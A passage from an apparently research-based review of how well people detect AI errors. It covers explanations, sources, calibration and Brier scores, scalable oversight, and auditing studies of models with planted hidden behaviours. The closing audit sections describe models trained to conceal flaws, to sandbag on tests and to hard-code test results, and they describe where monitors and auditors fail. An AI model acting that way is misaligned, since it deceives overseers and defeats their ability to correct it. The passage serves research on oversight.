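Two other studies compared text that supports an answer with material that people can use to check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was wrong on four of the eight. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

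Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as the place or main finding of a study. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the detail, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

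| Study and display | Correct acceptance rate | Error detection rate | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| Irons and colleagues: full article | 91% | 74% | 85.7% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
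| Retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 83.1% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Explanation | 98% | 41% | 80.8% | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The last two columns, the overall accuracy figures for the Theta experiment, and the two acceptance and detection rates for the article experiment are calculated from the published results. Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones.

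Theta's explanations raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7% but lowered error detection from 21.8% to 17.2%. They made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. The small gain in sensitivity is about one standard error (treating every answer as independent). Sources raised both accuracy and error detection, and their gain in sensitivity is about three standard errors.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. People caught 37.0% of Theta's errors when they clicked, 24.2% when they had sources but did not click, and 19.5% when they had no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference does not measure the effect of clicking. Even when people clicked, they missed most of the errors, although the sources were genuine and mostly accurate.

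Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, such as a claim that Brazil has over two thirds of the continent's people followed by figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

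In the article experiment, the explanation cut error detection from 74% to 41%, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08). Sensitivity was about the same in all three groups. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers, while the retrieved paragraphs made them a little stricter than the full article did.

How these results would look to a manager depends on how often the extracted details are wrong. If only 10% were wrong and the acceptance and detection rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 92% with the explanation, 89% with the full article and 84% with the retrieved paragraphs. The explanation would give the highest accuracy even though people using it would miss about 59 of every 100 errors, compared with 26 with the full article and 19 with the paragraphs. It would also be the fastest option, since people took 25 seconds per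 correct judgement with it, 33 with the paragraphs and 46 with the article.

Two features of the design probably made the explanation more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would assess whether each answer was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes contradicted a wrong one anyway. People who saw the explanation also had no access to the article. A reviewer who could open the source might catch more mistakes, unless the explanation persuaded her that she didn't need to look.

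### Persuasive wording and flawed reasoning

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive wording might do more damage. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned above a certain income. The language model that advised them was wrong on roughly a third of the student cases and a quarter of the income cases. People saw its prediction alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

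Accuracy was similar with every display (p = 0.44). Participants followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. Extreme persuasion may have made some participants less willing to follow the model. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Most experiments omit this feedback.

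Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, examined how well people notice faults in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a moral verdict. The researchers either left the reasoning sound or planted one flaw in it by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or text. Half of the verdicts disagreed with the dataset's label, which reflects annotators' consensus rather than a provable answer. The table shows how many people said the reasoning contained an error.

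| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People noticed more flaws when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported far more errors in sound reasoning, so part of the improvement was just a greater readiness to report errors. When the verdict looked right, almost half of them missed a plain contradiction. This matters for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check whether it reached a correct answer for a bad reason.

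Tone also affected how often people reported errors. They did so in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement with the verdict barely changed.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to spot, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common flaw in reasoning from six current models. The same six models did no better as evaluators. They detected between 30% and 68% of the missing steps, but between 70% and 94% of the contradictions. In a separate check, a prompt that told the evaluating model to look for omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. A firm that replaces its human reviewer with a second model would still have to choose between missed errors and false rejections.

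### Cases where explanations helped people catch errors

The clearest result in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was wrong on four of them. Depending on their group, they saw the model's answer alone or together with the model's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the probability the model assigned to each option.

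| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so greater deference cannot explain the result. They were also the only group to exceed the model's accuracy of 60%.

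The gain in accuracy is large, but the improvement in error correction is less certain. Each group had only 20 people, who together made 80 decisions on wrong predictions, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 20-point improvement runs from about five to 35 points. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which suggests that one is a copying mistake.

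The result differs from that of the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from the same test and found that explanations led to worse decisions when the model was wrong. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that experiment, but these did not appear to reduce error correction in the new study. The new explanations came from a much more recent model, and neither study shows which features of an explanation caused the difference.

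A parallel experiment with abstract visual puzzles showed no such benefit. Its 100 participants, 20 per group, also had a model that was wrong 40% of the time. Participants who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the model's errors, and those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, although the differences between displays were not quite significant (p = 0.055). In a smaller study, 27 people saw the explanation only after they had seen the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation.

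Some designers try to make people think by giving them more than one answer or only part of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on questions where a model had low confidence. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. The model was wrong on 62% of the 122 questions in the final test.

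In the first method, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model's main answer was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Most of the benefit therefore came from people adopting right answers. The figures don't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that this difference is evidence of over-reliance, because over-reliance should make people do worse when the model is wrong, and on average they did slightly better. The researchers also noticed that people fixed on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

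In the second method, the model broke each question into about nine smaller ones, people answered the ones it had low confidence in, and the model combined the results. This avoided the gap between right and wrong answers, but its success depended on the task. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and did not change on detecting deception. A person who answers only the questions a model selects will miss whatever the model fails to ask about. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the model wrote subquestions about gardening, and nobody had to answer whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously.

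### Evidence and argument

Ease of checking explains much of this. A quote or a retrieved paragraph can contradict the answer it accompanies. In the article experiment, a paragraph that should have supported a wrong detail would often give a different detail or not mention it, while an explanation could be fluent whether or not the detail was right. The logic questions fit this account too, because all the premises are on the page and a reader can compare each step of an explanation with them. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to translate the words back into shapes and solve much of the puzzle herself.

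But in two experiments, people caught fewer errors when evidence they could check came with an argument. In the DeepMind study, search results and quotes helped raters when shown alone, with an error detection rate of 64.0%, but the rate was about 45% for raters who also saw reasoning and verdicts. In the Theta experiment, adding an explanation to the same sources lowered error detection from 31.8% to 23.1%. People who saw both also clicked on sources slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

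A plausible explanation is that evaluators stop investigating when they read an argument, because it already answers their question and sounds equally confident when the answer is wrong. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. In the DeepMind study, reasoning alone lowered error detection by less than reasoning with a verdict did, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Arguments may therefore do most of their harm when they end in a verdict.

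The safer displays showed material from outside the model, such as a web page or an article, which could count against the answer, while the riskier ones showed text that a model had written to support an answer already given. An explanation can also be safer if readers can check its steps, as the logic questions suggest, or if its faults are visible, as with the population of Brazil. Better writing could remove those faults without making the answers more accurate.

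Evidence has drawbacks as well. People with retrieved paragraphs rejected 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a longer answer. The evidence in these studies was also unusually trustworthy. The DeepMind researchers guaranteed that every quote matched its source, and the paragraphs came straight from the article. If a model invented quotes or chose only favourable ones, they would serve as arguments for its answer rather than as evidence.

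### Written reasoning is not a record of the computation

All the explanations in these experiments were text, and text that justifies an answer may not describe how the model reached it. Kim and colleagues make this point about the explanations that language models give by default. It applies even more clearly to the explanations in their own study, which they obtained by telling a model that an answer was correct and asking why, even when the answer was false. Irons and colleagues also asked for a justification of an existing answer, and Marusich and colleagues had the model give its prediction before its reasons.

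The DeepMind assistant wrote its reasoning before its final verdict, but raters saw only one of up to 50 attempts, the one a scoring model rated highest among those that reached the majority verdict. Other attempts may have reached the same verdict through different reasoning.

These studies therefore measure how people respond to arguments and evidence about an answer. They provide only indirect evidence about tools that read a model's internal activations, which aim to show the computation itself. A more faithful account of the computation does not necessarily make the answer easier to check. For example, a display might correctly report that a feature labelled "tax deduction" was active when the model answered a client's question, but the reviewer would still not know whether the client may claim the deduction. The display would help her catch an error only if it pointed her to something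 she could verify, such as a rule the model had ignored, or if she had learned that a certain internal pattern tends to accompany wrong answers. Sentences generated from activations raise a further concern because they read like the explanations that made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

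## Confidence, calibration and reported trust

Experimenters ask the evaluator how likely each answer is to be right, because a record of accepted and rejected answers does not show how sure she was. An interpretability display might leave those decisions unchanged and still make her more certain of the wrong answers she accepts, so that she stops passing doubtful answers to a colleague.

### Calibration and the Brier score

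An evaluator is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Of the answers she calls 80% likely to be right, about 80% should be. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes a looser test that compares only average confidence with average accuracy. An evaluator could pass that test while being more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

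The Brier score, first proposed for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose the tax reviewer says "90% likely to be right" of every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time. She is off by 0.1 on each right answer and by 0.9 on each wrong one, so her score is

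0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The evaluator is perfectly calibrated and her score looks excellent, but she has not detected a single error and could have given the same ratings without reading the answers.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to split the score into parts that expose this. Under the names most forecasters use, the split is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

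- Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of answers at that level that are right. Despite the name, zero is the best value.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of right answers at each level and the overall share. It is high when the evaluator sorts answers into groups that differ in how often they are right.
- Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. The evaluator cannot change it.

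The table compares three hypothetical reviewers who each rate the same 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The second and third mark the same 200 answers as doubtful, and 80 of those are wrong. Only 20 of the other 800 are wrong.

| Stated probability of being right | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 90% | 90% |
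| 97.5% for 800, 60% for 200 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| 80% for 800, 30% for 200 | 0.0425 | 0.0225 | 0.110 | 73.3% | 40% |

The third reviewer has the worst Brier score, although her doubtful pile contains 80 of the 100 errors and the first reviewer doesn't separate out doubtful answers. She scores badly because she understates her confidence, which her manager could correct after noticing that 60% of the answers she rates at 30% are right. Nobody can correct the first reviewer's ratings, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

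The Brier score also becomes less informative as models improve, just as accuracy does. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, which is only 0.0099 when a model is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who identified every error with certainty would therefore score less than 0.01 better than one who reported 99% confidence every time.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The difference between the last two columns of the table is zero for the first reviewer and 25 points or more for the others. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls this difference "discrimination" when it is applied to people's own responses.

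Another measure, the area under the ROC curve, uses only the order of the ratings. It is the chance that the evaluator gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The ROC curve is a graph of how the two acceptance rates change as the threshold moves. The area under it is 0.5 for the first reviewer, the same as guessing, and 0.83 for the other two. Like d-prime, this area measures sensitivity, but it does not assume bell curves.

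Psychologists use a version of this measure for people's confidence in their own decisions. That confidence differs from the probability that an answer is right, since a reviewer who firmly rejects an answer gives it a low probability but is highly confident in her decision. Fleming and Lau prefer the area to a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy because the correlation also changes with a person's tendency to give high or low ratings.

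Fleming and Lau warn that the area under the type 2 ROC curve depends on how hard the task is. People who are guessing are right only by chance, so they can't tell their right decisions from their mistakes. A tool that makes a task easier can therefore increase the area even if people get no better at knowing when to doubt themselves. Fleming and Lau recommend comparing meta-d-prime, the sensitivity implied by the confidence ratings, with the d-prime of the decisions. If the ratio of meta-d-prime to d-prime is 0.7, people lose 30% of the evidence behind their decisions when they judge their confidence.

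### Chatting with a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected probabilities of this kind in two experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Both experiments used OpenAI models from 2023.

In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated a probability for each option unaided, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and stated their final probabilities. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had picked the right option on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always, and they could not look anything up.

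Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. The researchers hoped that considering both sides would make people less inclined to favour whatever the model said.

| | Chat only | Arguments for both options, then chat |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |
| Average shift towards the model's answer (log odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |

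Unaided accuracy was 55%, barely above chance. Accuracy after the chat was 71% across both groups, significantly below the 75% that participants would have reached by accepting the model's direct answers (p = 0.007). A possible £6 bonus, which only some participants knew about, made no significant difference.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly, for an error detection rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies a correct acceptance rate of about 82%. But in 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right option during the chat, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions from the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model whose mistakes are consistent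 with one another.

The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (p = 0.43). But in an exploratory analysis, people who had read them were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), with no measurable loss on the others. The similar "debate" display in the DeepMind study had no clear effect on accuracy on either set of questions, so the benefit may depend on the chat that followed or on the particular questions.

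### How the Brier score can favour the group that catches fewer errors

The arguments helped people catch errors but worsened their Brier scores (p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues do not state which of two common versions of the score they used, and both groups' scores look too high for the version defined above, so the scores are useful only for comparing the two groups.

They attribute the reversal to three facts: the groups were about equally accurate, the group without arguments was more confident in the model's answers, and the model was usually right. An invented example in which the model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly shows how these facts combine.

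A deferential evaluator always gives the model's answer a probability of 80%. A sceptical evaluator rejects five of the model's right answers and five of its wrong ones, and gives a probability of 60% to whichever answer she chooses. Both evaluators answer 75 questions correctly.

| | Deferential | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Errors caught | 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.19 | 0.21 |
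| Brier score, model right | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, model wrong | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Right answers are three times as common as wrong ones, so the sceptical evaluator's small penalties for hesitating on right answers add up to more than the deferential evaluator's large penalties on wrong ones. If the model were right only half the time and each evaluator treated right and wrong answers as before, the deferential evaluator would score 0.34 and the sceptical one about 0.25. Recchia and colleagues likewise caution that their result may not hold under other conditions.

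The sceptical evaluator is underconfident. She is right 75% of the time but reports only 60% confidence. The overall Brier score combines this underconfidence with her better record on errors, so a reader cannot tell from the score which of the two a display has changed.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Study 2 gave people more time and better means of checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same legal topics, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

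Final accuracy was 73% with this guidance and 74% without it (p = 0.19). A separate group of ten people who did their research without seeing any AI output also scored 73%. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than everyone in the main experiment, although two others scored below 60%. The group is too small to show that GPT-4's answers were useless, but combining an answer from GPT-4 with 20 minutes of research seems to have improved accuracy little over either one alone.

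Participants stated their probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and after their research. In both groups, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

The shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes explanations from people who had become more confident in a wrong answer. Several had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

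Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right, so some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. An evaluator who starts at 75% confidence should rise to 81% if she finds nothing and drop to zero if she finds a contradiction. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 57%, but in the experiment average confidence in wrong answers rose.

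Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. People may have become more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim in its reasoning. The web pages could also have been misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and 12 such questions are too few to rule this out.

According to the published figures for Study 1, the average shift after the chat would raise the confidence of someone who began at 50% in GPT-4's answer to 82% when it was right and to 69% when it was wrong. An average over all questions would have concealed this problem, because it combines a large gain where GPT-4 was right with a loss where it was wrong. On that average, the probability that participants gave to the correct answer rose by an amount that would take someone from 50% to about 76%.

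Researchers need to report confidence separately for right and wrong outputs. If a tool raises both, it makes people more confident in the model's outputs even when they are wrong. A tool that helps people find errors should lower their confidence in wrong outputs, even if they still accept many of those outputs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that an AI system can help people make better decisions if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants who saw explanations of an AI helper's confidence were more likely to follow its wrong advice when the helper was overconfident, and less likely when its confidence was suitably low. Showing a model's confidence can therefore help or hinder people in detecting its errors, depending on how reliably that confidence is lower when the model is wrong.

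### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or people working alone. The tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which asked about long stories that participants did not have time to read in full. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

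Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). If cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have led to more right answers. Recchia and colleagues propose that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

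This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70. If the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, it is right on 42 of the other 60, so she gets 82 by answering the questions she knows and deferring on the rest. She has corrected 12 of the model's 30 errors without examining its reasoning. Suppose a newer model also gets 70 right, but these include all 40 that she knows. She can no longer correct any of its errors, so her score falls to 70.

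This kind of human advantage is therefore likely to shrink as models learn more of what their evaluators know. It was largely absent from Study 1, where Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants could barely answer on their own.

The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive, because hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if cross-examination helped. On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. Cross-examination would have been of little use there because participants had not read the stories, so the gain on that task needs another explanation.

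Other evidence shows that people do defer more when they are unsure. In the smaller visual-puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people stated their confidence before seeing the model's prediction. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had reported the lowest of five confidence levels and 35.9% of the time if they had reported the highest. An evaluator who defers when unsure catches errors only where she is confident, so her confidence needs to reflect what she knows.

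### Trust, satisfaction and the feeling of understanding

Many studies give people a questionnaire at the end instead of asking about each output. Trust questions measure whether people feel they can depend on the system, satisfaction questions whether they found its explanations useful and sufficient, and understanding questions whether they believe they know how the system works. A single rating covers correct and incorrect outputs together, so it cannot show whether people doubted the incorrect ones.

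Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared such ratings with performance in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They had 136 people check eight answers, half of them wrong, to questions about short texts. Depending on the group, participants saw words highlighted by a person or by one of two automatic methods, various written explanations, or no explanation. Overall, participants accepted 94.7% of the right answers and caught 52.0% of the wrong ones.

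People who trusted the system more tended to make fewer correct judgements (correlation −0.38). So did people who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26). People were slightly more likely to be correct when they were more confident in an individual judgement (+0.15).

The differences between groups showed the same pattern. Highlights from integrated gradients, an automatic method, received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, but people who saw them judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw the higher-rated human highlights and 79% for those who saw no highlights. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.28). Pafla and colleagues suspect that the unhelpful highlights made people read the text more carefully. In another comparison, people trusted the system significantly more when it quoted the text than when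 it gave explanations written by ChatGPT, but both groups judged 81 of 120 answers correctly.

The negative correlation with trust partly reflects the high share of wrong answers. Suppose a trusting person accepts 98% of right answers and catches 40% of wrong ones, while a sceptical person accepts 90% and catches 64%. If half the answers are wrong, the sceptic is more accurate, by 77% to 69%. If only 5% are wrong, the trusting person is more accurate, by 95% to 89%, although she still misses more errors. A study with a reliable model could therefore find that trust correlates with better performance, and a designer might wrongly conclude that raising trust made people better judges. Correlating trust separately with the correct acceptance rate and the error detection rate would avoid this mistake.

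Confidence in an AI system can also be unrelated to results. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans with or without advice from generative AI. Plans written with advice included 55.5% of the points on the scoring list, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it. People who were more confident in themselves wrote more complete plans, but confidence in the AI did not predict completeness.

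Questionnaires are still useful because a rise in reported trust can alert researchers to possible deference. In the study by Srinivasan and Thomason, doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when they reported high trust. But higher trust cannot show that a tool works, and even data scientists have misplaced their trust in interpretability tools. People asked to rate an explanation may instead be rating the answer it supports. Pafla and colleagues found that ratings of quality and helpfulness depended more on whether the answer was right than on the type of explanation. They suggest that people also approve of highlights that mark the words they would have chosen themselves.

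The feeling of understanding is even harder to interpret. Fleming and Lau point out that a single self-rating may differ from someone's performance because the person tends to rate themselves high or low in general, or because they can't judge how well they are doing. Asking people to predict the model's output is a better test of understanding, but people who predict it well may still miss the model's errors, as the people who best predicted the apartment-price formula's output did.

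## Audits in which the flaw is known to the experimenters

Some researchers test interpretability tools on models in which they have planted a flaw, because evaluators can feel they understand a model when they don't. The researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user, and give it to an auditor who does not know what the behaviour is. The auditor investigates, with or without a tool that uses the model's internals, and reports what seems to be wrong. The researchers then compare the report with the behaviour they planted.

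With this design, researchers know the right answer for certain. They can also test the kinds of tools developers want for oversight, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles.

An auditor judges a whole model instead of a single output. Finding a planted flaw corresponds to detecting an error, and clearing a sound model to accepting a right answer. Most audits measure only detection. They usually leave out sound models, rarely measure the auditor's confidence, and involve few or no human auditors.

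### Success rates in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour, one based on example conversations and the other on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, again using two methods, one stronger than the other, which produced 56 models in total.

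The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. In these tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, such as fragments of raw text for the audited model to continue. The three tools did not use the audited model's internals.

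Five tools used a model's internals: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and two kinds of steering, which changes the model's activations while it answers. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Change in success with tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
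| Conversations | weaker | less than one point |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 points |

The averages combine tools with very different results. In the first group, the agent did 11 points worse when the model was steered towards honesty than with chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Models steered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little in any group.

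Access to internals helped a lot with some behaviours. One set of models was biased against AI regulation. In the models trained on documents with the weaker method, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. However, it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

An agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool displays it. When a model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

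Other tools drew the agent away from investigations that would have succeeded. Agents that read summaries of earlier conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the model's excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found its strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. This resembles deference, because the agent investigated what the tool pointed to and neglected the rest.

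The best result for access to internals comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The auditor had to find the single hidden motive behind dozens of a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Most attempts still failed, and the test involved only one flawed model. Because the tool's descriptions can be false, Anthropic looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

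### What the success rates mean for human auditors

A detection rate alone overstates the skill of an auditor who reports flaws too readily. Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, and wrong guesses are not penalised. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them, which is better than the agent did with its best tool. The agent did not have the list, but a tool could still raise its success rate just by making its ten guesses more varied.

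If an AI agent finds a flaw much more often with a tool, the tool's output must contain useful information, which a person could in principle use too. If the agent gains nothing, that is weaker evidence that the tool wouldn't help people, because an expert might notice what a small model missed. The agent's success rates also don't show whether people would believe a false lead more or less readily than the agent did.

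There is little direct evidence on how well people do in these audits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models and asked the auditors how confident they were. In the final game, one team of three or four people had to say which of five models were underperforming on tests they could have passed. After a first phase of up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of underperformance at 91% to 95% for the three sound models, and at 25% and 93% for the two flawed ones. These probabilities give a Brier score of 0.63, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50%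 every time.

The result shows that auditors can be confidently wrong about sound models, but not how often this happens. Three false accusations out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. The opposing team had also designed some of the sound models to attract suspicion, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their stated probabilities. The same people can't repeat the game, because they now know the answers.

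AI auditors make larger tests possible. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients. They then made 24 flawed copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each of the 32 models three times and was not told which had flaws. It could get predictions from the models but could not inspect their internals.

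It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, with an average of 17.3 problems per audit, compared with 10.0 for the flawed models. A hospital that rejected every model with a listed problem would have rejected almost all the flawed models and most of the clean ones.

Most of these problems were real. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance, but most of those failures described real irregularities that were too small to count. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The order of the list was informative for flawed models, since the auditor put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. On clean models, the first problem listed was often one the program could not find.

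The auditor also estimated the probability that each surprising relationship it had noticed would hold in later patients. These estimates had a Brier score of 0.30, again worse than answering 50% every time. In a small side test, the auditor described two neural networks about equally well with and without access to their weights.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

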